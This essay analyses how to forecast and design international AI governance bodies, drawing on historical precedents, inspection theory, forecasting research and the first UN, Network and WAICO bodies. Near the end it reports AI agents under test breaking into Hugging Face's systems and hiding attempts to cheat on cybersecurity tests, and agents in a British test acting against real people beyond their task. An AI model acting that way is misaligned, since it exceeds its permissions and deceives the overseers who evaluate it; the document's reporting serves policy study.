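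A forecast for a joint AI project depends on which precedent the forecaster starts from. The United States led in a strategic technology and offered to share it through an international body both in 1946, with the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, and in 1962, with the satellite proposal that led to Intelsat. A forecaster who starts from the Baruch Plan will expect the negotiations to fail, while one who starts from Intelsat will expect an agreement within about two years, a working system five years later, and the leading country to lose its majority within a decade. One big reason for the difference is that the Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union's consent, whereas the American negotiators of the 1960s avoided the UN partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall the talks. An AI project among allies is therefore closer to Intelsat, but including China would make it more like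 the Baruch Plan.

Even for allies, some of the causes of Intelsat's success are missing. The American government started the project because it wanted a quick victory in the space race, and it hasn't proposed anything similar for AI. It also controlled the rockets, while private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips. The Soviet Union didn't set up a rival system until 1971, and that system stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so the country had little need for international satellites. China, by contrast, has strong AI companies and good reason to keep developing AI. Forethought adds that the United States now depends more on its allies, for example for Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. This gives the allies a better claim to a real share of control, but might also make them hold out for better terms.

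The lesson about giving up control is the least safe to apply to AI. In the 1960s, all parties expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States accepted that it would have to renegotiate from a weaker position. In AI, the leader might instead be stronger by the time of renegotiation, which is also a problem for MacAskill's interim treaty. Forethought concedes that this might make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. Intelsat also offers almost no evidence about safety, because if a bad decision by its board wasted a satellite, the members could launch another.

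## What theory and expert forecasts can predict

A forecast for a shared AI project depends heavily on whether it starts from the Baruch Plan or from Intelsat. Theory partly avoids this dependence on the choice of precedent. Theorists start from what each government wants and what it can find out about the others, then work out which agreements all of them would keep. This method can be applied to an entirely new institution, although claims about what governments want still come from experience.

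### How the problem shapes the institution

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argued in 2001 that states design institutions to solve particular problems of cooperation, so the design should follow from the problem. They distinguish four kinds of problem:

- **Enforcement:** how much a state could gain by breaking the agreement.
- **Distribution:** how strongly states disagree about which of several possible agreements to choose.
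- **Number:** how many states matter, and how unequal they are.
- **Uncertainty:** how little states know about what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works.

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" (2001) offers 16 conjectures about who can join an institution, which issues it covers, how much a central body does, who controls it and how easily its terms can change. One implies that when nobody knows how a technology will develop, states will want flexible terms, such as escape clauses or a fixed date for renegotiation, because they fear being stuck with a bad deal.

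Most of these problems are severe for AI. The conjectures therefore imply a central body that collects information, terms that are easy to revise, extra votes for the biggest contributors, and a package that combines safety rules with benefits such as chips. Belfield's agency and MacAskill's project have several of these features. This overlap only weakly supports the theory, because both proposals are partly based on older institutions that the theory was meant to explain.

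In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) collected the results of eight case studies by other researchers, on subjects from prisoners of war to airline routes. Of 37 findings, 25 strongly supported one of their conjectures about how states design international institutions, and four strongly contradicted one. All five studies that looked at flexibility found that institutions were more flexible where states were more uncertain about the world.

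The theory failed worst on membership. It implied that states would keep out likely cheats, but all three studies that checked this found otherwise. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of German factories that pollute a river flowing into the Netherlands. Keeping Germany out of an agreement would not clean the water, so the Dutch do better to pay the polluters to stop. An AI agency made up only of American allies has the same weakness if the models that worry its members come from China.

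The test was fairly easy for the theory to pass, because each researcher chose which conjectures to address and nobody had to compare them with rival explanations. One such explanation is imitation. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cites research by Bernhard Reinsberg and Oliver Westerwinter which found that states model new organisations on existing ones with similar members and tasks, because copying takes little effort and reduces uncertainty. If so, the form of an AI agency may be easy to predict, but it may suit an older problem better than AI.

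The conjectures also explain an institution's design, but not whether it works. Koremenos and colleagues accept that many designs fail because states misjudge their situation or how others will respond. In a reply, *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that people need a different kind of knowledge to design real institutions than to explain past ones.

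### When both sides can accept inspections

A narrower theory supports more definite conclusions about inspections. An inspector who looks for a banned weapon also sees how well the site is guarded and what else is there. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this often makes agreement impossible even when both sides would gain from one. Inspections must reveal enough that a state expects to be caught if it cheats, but if they reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

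Their model has one state that could arm and another that inspects it, though they get similar results when both sides can do both. Suppose country B could secretly build a banned AI system and country A wants to inspect B's data centres. The numbers here are invented:

1. The two countries divide benefits worth 1 unit a year. Each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so lasting peace is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units.
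2. Without a deal, B will try to build the system, so A acts first, with sanctions, sabotage or an arms race. This leaves A with 5 units and B with 3, and destroys the other 2.
3. Trying to build the system costs B 0.1 units a year and has a 20% chance of success each year. Success would allow B to get 8 of the 10 units.
4. Inspectors catch an attempt with probability *t* each year. What they learn also shifts *g* × *t* units from B to A in any conflict, so *g* measures how many other secrets the inspections expose.

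B will keep the deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain:

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (5 + *gt*) − 0.1

The left side is the 2 units that peace saves, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because inspectors catch B or because B succeeds and reveals the system. The right side is B's expected gain from the system, compared with a conflict in which A uses what the inspectors learned, minus the cost of trying.

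The deal must also be safe. A could attack using the inspectors' information, which would be worth 5.5 + 0.9*gt* units to it. B could expel the inspectors and start building, which would be worth 3.5. If these add up to more than 10, no division of the benefits will keep both countries in the deal:

9 + 0.9*gt* ≤ 10

| Secrets exposed (*g*) | Lowest chance of detection that deters B | Highest chance that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
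|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 35% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 41% | 56% | Yes |
| 3 | 49% | 37% | No |

When *g* is 2, the countries can agree on inspections that catch between 41% and 56% of attempts. When *g* is 3, a deal would still save 2 units, but none is possible because any inspections B would accept are too weak to deter it.

If inspections expose no other secrets, A can have all the access it needs, so a deal is possible however tempting cheating is. Temptation matters much more when inspections put secrets at risk. An article on War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It notes that some arms treaties rested on both sides being vulnerable, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. In the example with *g* = 2, raising B's prize from 8 units to 9 rules out a deal, because inspectors would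 have to catch 57% of attempts to cheat, but B could safely allow only enough access to catch 46%.

### How well the inspection model fits history

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on arms races that account for about 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them, so the naval treaties did not need inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed intrusive inspections. Britain refused such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know.

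In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed to less access, and the United States developed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. In the example's terms, the sensor reduced *g* without reducing *t* much.

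These cases fit the model well, but they also show how hard it would have been to use in advance. Coe and Vaynman rely mostly on what officials wrote at the time to judge how dangerous inspections seemed, and Soviet leaders changed their minds about that danger during the missile talks. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, which could explain both the change and the treaty. The model is good evidence about the conditions for a deal but much weaker evidence about when they will arise.

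For AI, the theory suggests that governments will agree to count chips in large civilian data centres long before they let foreigners examine models or military systems. Like battleships, large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide. But if the same building also holds intelligence work or valuable company secrets, *g* could be high even for a simple inspection. Governments could measure *g* before founding an agency by running trial inspections and asking their own spies what a visitor could have learned.

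Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could avoid the problem by telling A only whether B is complying. This works only if B trusts the inspectorate to keep everything else secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage, so they do not always make agreement easier.

### Where theories disagree

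Theories can also differ on the direction of an effect. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build powerful AI, where taking more care means going more slowly. They found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take less care. A 2024 RAND Corporation paper argues almost the reverse, that states will compete more dangerously if they cannot see their rivals' capabilities. The two theories therefore imply opposite effects for a body that published each country's AI capabilities.

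Both papers might be right, but in different situations. Learning that a rival is far behind should calm a race, while learning that it is equally advanced could intensify it. Neither paper can establish which effect is larger in practice. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that existing models of AI competition "lack empirical anchoring".

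Wallsten's example of successful theory is RAND's work on nuclear strategy. Over about 15 years from the late 1940s, researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed ideas that influenced later arms control, such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But RAND's belief that people behave rationally and predictably contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam. Its game theory also dealt mostly with two players, while AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. Wallsten admits that nobody knows whether the useful ideas would have emerged without RAND.

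### How a new body could do harm

Theory is more useful for identifying possible harms, because a single mechanism is easier to understand than the total effect of an institution. Each of the following mechanisms has caused problems before and depends on conditions that people can look for in a draft charter.

Rational design assumes that states will abandon an organisation that does not serve them. Barnett and Finnemore disputed this in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They argued that international bureaucracies get their authority from impersonal rules, and that the same rules can lead staff to put procedure before the mission. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsis. Headquarters forbade a raid because it would exceed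 the mission's mandate, and the genocide began three months later. Nobody knows how much a raid would have changed. Staff are most likely to put procedure before the mission when an organisation has a vague mission, no clear measure of success and little fear of closure.

Powerful states can also capture an international body and use it for their own purposes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq during the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq then blocked inspectors from palaces and security offices, which American officials took as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. An inspectorate is vulnerable to capture when its information has military value and one member state supplies many of its staff or much of its equipment.

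Industries can capture regulators too. Whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946, and for most of its first two decades it set quotas too high for the largest whales to recover. The risk is greatest when the regulated industry has most of the expertise and the governments with the most votes profit from the industry. Delaying regulation may increase the risk. Wallsten cites work by the economist Steven Callander that describes regulation as a race between officials, who are learning about a new industry, and the industry, which is gaining political power.

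False reassurance does harm when people relax their own precautions because an official body has approved something. Iraq's clean record in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections before 1991 is an example. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that tests cannot yet certify that an AI model is safe, partly because small changes to a test's wording can change the result.

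Suppose ten models are dangerous and users' own precautions stop half of them from doing harm, so five do harm. An agency then tests the models, blocks the dangerous ones it catches, and certifies the rest. Users trust the certified models and stop only a quarter of the dangerous ones that remain. If the tests catch six, three of the remaining four do harm, which is fewer than without the agency. If the tests catch only two, six of the remaining eight do harm, which is more. In this example, certification increases harm if the tests catch fewer than a third of the dangerous models.

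The harm from slowed innovation is harder to see. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which they had engineered to supply vitamin A. The same year, governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which lets a country refuse imports of genetically modified organisms without scientific certainty of harm. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Critics blame precautionary rules for much of the delay, but early versions of the rice also supplied too little vitamin A. Harm from slowed innovation is most likely when a product needs approval before release and the officials who grant it aren't blamed for delays.

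An organisation can also spread dangerous knowledge. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their work on uranium enrichment in a joint company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. National laboratories have leaked secrets too, so a joint AI project would increase this danger only if it gave more people access than separate projects would.

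An institution can also make its founders' temporary advantage permanent. The victors of the Second World War gave themselves vetoes in the UN Security Council, and Koremenos and colleagues note that Germany and Japan have never been able to gain permanent seats. This happens when founders write the voting rules at the height of their power and nobody can change those rules without their consent. The danger would be much greater in an organisation that controlled the most capable AI than in one that passes resolutions.

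Finally, rules can outlast the reasons for them. A 1961 UN treaty put cannabis in its strictest category, alongside heroin, and governments removed it from that category only in 2020, after many of them had allowed medical use. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposed AI treaties with thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation. If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, a model that now takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would take 10<sup>21</sup> in about 13 years. Some of the researchers they cite want thresholds reviewed every few months, while one draft treaty would have states meet at least once a year. Outdated rules are most likely to persist when they stay in force by default and changing them requires broad agreement.

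These mechanisms apply more to some proposals than to others. A Global AI Observatory could give people false reassurance or become too attached to its own procedures, but it would have little power for anyone to capture. An inspectorate would add the risks of espionage and outdated thresholds. A joint development project would be exposed to nearly all of these harms, especially concentrated power. Theory can be used to rank the proposals by their exposure to these harms, but it can't be used to estimate how often each harm would occur.

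### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasters can estimate the probability of events, and researchers can later check those estimates. Between the 1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to make about 28,000 predictions, mostly on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained events with one big theory did worse than those who combined many ideas. This is a reason not to base a forecast for an AI agency on any single model, including Coe and Vaynman's.

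Later results were better. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. The top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently accurate on questions such as whether a government would fall or two countries would sign an agreement. Most of the questions had a precise answer within about a year. Tetlock has noted that, in the earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

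The decline is faster for some subjects than others. In 2023 Tetlock and three co-authors scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both are rare and slow, so slowness alone does not explain the difference. Specialists may therefore have useful knowledge about the long-term spread of a dangerous technology, though this is one result about one technology.

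Most forecasts about an AI agency also depend on how capable AI will be when the agency opens. Someone who is good at predicting what diplomats will do can still greatly underestimate or overestimate AI progress. If AI progressed faster than expected, many forecasts would be wrong at once, so averaging them would not remove the error. A government would learn more from separate estimates for slow and fast progress than from a single figure.

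Long-term estimates of catastrophe are even less certain. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert said 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups together, and nobody will be able to check either estimate in time to use it. An agency that cut this risk by a tenth would lower it by about 0.04 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate and 0.3 on the experts'.

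### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Governments often estimate what a new rule will cost, and economists sometimes compare those estimates with the actual costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, does this for 28 rules, mostly American rules on the environment and workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

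For American federal rules, estimates of the cost per unit, such as a tonne of pollution removed, were often accurate, and were too low about as often as they were too high. Much of the error in estimates of total cost came from overestimating how much the rules would achieve. Many removed less pollution than expected, partly because some firms did not comply. These errors are therefore weak evidence that warnings about the cost of AI regulation are exaggerated.

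Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100 tonnes of pollution at $1,000 a tonne, but it removes only 70 tonnes at that price. The total cost is $70,000 instead of $100,000, but the benefit is also 30% lower, so the rule is no better value than expected. An AI testing rule could likewise cost less than predicted because developers found cheaper tests, or because half of them ignored it.

Predicted unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, partly because firms invented cheaper methods. This gives some reason to expect that AI companies would find cheaper ways to comply if a rule set a goal and left the method to them. The sample was small, though, and included only rules that someone had later studied. None of them covered a technology that changed as fast as AI.

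### Rules for an industry that never arrived

The negotiations over deep seabed mining show what can go wrong when governments design an institution around a forecast. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, called for treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies wanted its manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt, and many people expected a profitable industry within a couple of decades. From 1973 to 1982, governments negotiated in great detail over who would get the profits.

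The resulting UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an International Seabed Authority to license mining. A company that applied for a site had to propose two, so that the authority could reserve one for poor countries or for its own mining business, the Enterprise. Other rules limited production to protect mines on land and could require companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise. The United States refused to sign, and several other industrial countries also stayed out.

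Then metal prices fell, and mining on land remained cheaper. In 1994 governments removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer before anyone had mined commercially, and by 2025 nobody had. The United States has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without waiting for the authority.

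The negotiators forecast poorly, and they made the error more damaging by writing detailed production limits and profit-sharing rules for an industry whose costs nobody knew. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has lasted better, made broader promises that did not depend on when space travel would become profitable, including a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A later agreement on sharing the Moon's resources attracted few members and none of the leading space powers. These cases suggest that an AI treaty should be more cautious about dividing future profits than about banning a few dangerous acts.

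Maas lists the seabed rules among cases in which international lawyers got ahead of technology, along with a debate in the 1950s about a "Center of the Earth Treaty" and later ones about controlling the weather. But Maas also describes the opposite risk, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to govern it well, and by the time people do, powerful interests have grown around it. AI is already in wide use, so the risk of planning for an industry that never appears is much smaller than it was for the seabed, but institutions could still be planned for the wrong version of AI.

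### Which questions forecasters can answer

Subtracting forecasters' probability of a catastrophe without an AI agency from their probability with one can give a badly misleading estimate of the agency's effect, because a catastrophe may itself lead governments to found the agency. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident before 2030, and governments would have a 60% chance of founding an agency if it happened and a 10% chance if it didn't. The chance of both an accident and an agency is 30%, and the chance of an agency without an accident is 5%. An accident therefore happens in 86% (30 ÷ 35) of the futures that have an agency, compared with 31% (20 ÷ 65) of the others.

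An accurate forecaster would therefore report a difference of 55 percentage points even though the agency caused no accidents. Asking only about accidents after the agency opens would help, but a country that has just had one accident may be more likely to have another. It is better to ask what would happen if governments were evenly split on creating the agency and one unrelated vote decided it. Even then, only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

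| Question about a proposed AI body | What theory offers | What forecasters offer |
|---|---|---|
| Will named governments sign a specific text within a year? | A list of obstacles | Good accuracy if the wording is precise |
| Under what conditions will rivals accept inspections? | A fairly good answer | Useful estimates of whether those conditions will arise soon |
| Will a penalty make cheating less attractive? | Usually the direction | A rough size, where similar penalties exist |
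| What will AI be able to do in five years? | Very little | Wide ranges, probably not very accurate |
| How much will the body change the risk of catastrophe? | Possible mechanisms in both directions | Numbers that nobody can check in time |

A government considering an inspectorate could get useful answers to the first three questions before signing a treaty. It could ask whether China would accept a specified trial inspection within a year, and then learn from the result. Answers to the last two questions should have much less influence on the treaty's details, and more on how easily members can change those details.

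## What the first international AI bodies have shown so far

Four AI bodies have started work or been founded since late 2024. All four are much closer to observatories than to inspectorates, so they give governments some evidence about the less coercive proposals and very little about the more coercive ones.

| Body | Start | Members | Money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025, members appointed February 2026 | 40 experts | Existing UN resources and donations | Publishes assessments |
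| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025, first session July 2026 | Open to all UN members, companies and others | Existing UN resources and donations | Holds discussions |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Members' own institutes do the testing | Agrees on testing methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding states | No figure in the launch announcement | A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out |

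### The UN panel and its first brief

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Panel to summarize existing research once a year and write briefs on particular subjects. The Panel may not recommend policies or cover military AI. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

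António Guterres chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel has no authority over anyone, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might become.

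Members had less than five months to write their first report. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described the process in June, in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups each drafted a part, and every member could read and attend everything. Ressa said agreement across national lines was surprisingly easy, but warned that consensus has a drawback, because 40 people move towards moderate positions to reach it. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If a panel like this expresses only mild concern, that is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

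Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the incident in its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September. The brief concludes that three conditions for losing control of AI came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It attributes this to neglected cybersecurity and to training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

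The Panel took about two months, whereas a new ICAO standard takes about two years. This is good evidence that a UN body can publish quickly about AI, at least in an "advance unedited version", but not that one could agree on rules or carry out inspections as quickly.

The Panel's independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't bar people who have them. A ban would exclude many experts because industry funds much of the field. The brief strongly criticized OpenAI, which is some evidence that donors don't soften the Panel's findings, but they could still influence which subjects it chooses.

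Without the Panel, governments would still have had summaries of much of this research. Belfield notes that Bengio was already leading reports on the state of the science for the AI summits in 2024. The Panel adds members from 33 countries and direct access to every UN member. Governments that distrust American or British experts may take its findings more seriously, but it is too early to tell.

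### The Dialogue, the Network and WAICO

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). It meets for at most two days a year, and its regular product is a summary by the co-chairs. Its clearest potential benefit is inclusion, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries were outside the major international initiatives on AI governance. The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be a harder test because the co-chairs have to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

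The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and concentrated on the science of evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 confirmed the change. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). In July 2026 they published their first agreed guide to testing, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers steps such as running an evaluation, tracking its results and debugging it.

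WAICO has done the least so far, but it has the most formal structure. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was still being set up, and a signed agreement doesn't guarantee that it will open. The International Trade Organization never opened, even though its charter had been signed.

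SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: training people in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards. China announced 5,000 training places for developing countries around the launch, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Adopting them could help a country with no standards of its own, but could also make it dependent on Chinese suppliers. Kenya is the only country on both SESEC's list of WAICO members and the Network's list, so it may be a useful place to compare the two bodies' effects.

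### Mostly outputs so far

Reports, a conference, joint tests, a testing guide and training places are all outputs. Several governments' institutes have also learned to run the same tests in similar ways, which is the closest these bodies have come to an outcome. This changes how testers work, but it matters mainly if developers later behave differently. The bodies have had no visible impact on the risks themselves, which is unsurprising because the oldest is two years old.

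A report can seem to have influenced leaders just because of when it came out. The Panel released its brief as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, where many raised concerns about AI, but the Hugging Face breach would have worried some of them without the brief.

Four kinds of early sign would show more, although each has a weak version that proves little.

| Sign | Weak version | Stronger version |
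|---|---|---|
| Data access | The Panel uses records that companies have already published | A company gives it logs that it would have preferred to keep private |
| Joint tests | Institutes test a model that anyone can download | They test an unreleased model, and the developer delays or changes it |
| Changed company practice | A firm announces a policy it had already planned | Several firms drop a practice soon after the Panel criticises it, and say why |
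| Cited findings | A minister quotes the Panel in a speech | A law uses the Panel's definition or threshold |

The stronger signs are much more informative because they would rarely appear if the body made no difference. Suppose a body without penalties has a 15% chance of changing what companies do, roughly the base rate for other organisations. If ministers would quote 90% of useful bodies and 70% of useless ones, a quotation raises that chance only to 18%. If companies would hand over private logs to 40% of useful bodies but only 5% of useless ones, access to the logs raises it to 59%. These percentages are guesses, but access to logs would still be the more informative sign even with fairly different numbers.

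### The joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests, two of them in 2025. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They examined its general knowledge, tendency to make up answers and ability in several languages. Testers used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods so that they could see how differences in method affected the results. The Network reported lessons about the process "rather than the output of the testing itself".

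The next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, across five categories such as privacy and violent crime. People and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied with the language and the type of harm. An agency that tested only in English could therefore certify a model that was less safe in Telugu.

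In July 2025 the Network published a test of AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The AI Security Institute explains that the goal was again to improve the method and to work towards common practices for testing agents.

These trials resolved an earlier uncertainty by showing that institutes in different countries can, with a lot of work on method, test the same model and understand why their results differ. This is useful for a scheme like Trager and colleagues', which would need to compare one country's oversight with another's. But the tests are poor evidence about how a developer would react to a bad result, because the Network was studying its own methods. The United States co-led the pilot and hosted the San Diego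 meeting, but it is not on the published list of participants for either 2025 test. Its institute promises to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the Network, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency.

Testing AI systems can also do harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. By October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Hugging Face breach also began during a test. An international agency that ran many such tests would need strong security of its own from the start.

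### How to run a practice inspection

Belfield leaves trial audits and inspections of data centres to the last phase of his plan. The coded challenges he suggests for locating chips could also help auditors find undeclared training runs, because a chip busy with one may not answer in time. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the usage reports match what they see.

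A practice inspection could measure how well this works:

1. A country volunteers a civilian data centre.
2. A separate team secretly sets up some violations, such as missing chips or an undeclared training run, and keeps a record of them.
3. Inspectors, who don't know what the team has done, carry out the audit.
4. The organisers compare the inspectors' findings with the record.
5. The host's security service lists everything else the visitors could have learned.

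Steps 4 and 5 would give estimates of the two quantities that matter most in Coe and Vaynman's theory, the chance of detection and the secrets exposed. In the earlier example with moderate secrecy, a deal was possible only if inspectors caught between 41% and 56% of attempts. If they found ten of 20 planted violations, the estimate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus 7.5 points would take about 170 planted violations. A few practice inspections can therefore show that a scheme hardly works, but they can't measure detection precisely enough to fine-tune it.

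Pilots with few members raise the selection problem again, because the countries that volunteer are likely to be the easiest cases. If twice as many countries wanted to join a pilot as it could handle, the organisers could reduce this problem by drawing lots and comparing the winners with the losers. With only a dozen countries, however, chance differences between the two groups could still outweigh the pilot's effect. WAICO has a better opportunity with its 5,000 training places. If more people apply than it can take, it could choose among qualified applicants at random and later compare how many in each group had found work in AI or advised a government. This would test the training well, but not the whole organisation.

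### Starting small and adding powers later

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) propose an international framework built around one lead agency, either new or converted from an existing body. Its first tasks would be discussion and standards. They distinguish hard from soft law by how precise the rules are, how binding they are, and whether a third party interprets and enforces them. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences. Soft law is usually quicker to agree on and easier to revise, and governments give up less before they know what they need.

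A body could also grow one dimension at a time. States could first agree on a precise way to test models, then promise to use it, and finally let a third party judge whether they had kept that promise. The Network's guide is a start on the first step. Each step would produce evidence about whether to take the next, and governments could stop if the results were bad.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, make a similar case about membership in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They want a coalition of committed states to start an international AI agency without waiting for a universal treaty, and they would not let the United States and China "hold the entire process hostage at the outset". The agency would give the Network a permanent home and support common standards for testing and incident reporting, but it would not license every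 model.

A weak start may become permanent, however. The ozone and climate regimes both began with a treaty that set no binding cuts. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol within two years, and by 1990 governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The 1992 climate convention led to a 1997 agreement with binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Starting without binding cuts worked for ozone, where few companies made CFCs and substitutes were cheap. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no low-cost substitute offers the advantages of having the best model.

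The Network's first two years are some evidence for this objection. Belfield expected the Network to lead to agreed safeguards and then to monitoring. Instead, it dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated on measurement. These changes may have kept the United States involved, and monitoring requires better measurement anyway, but the Network hasn't become noticeably stronger.

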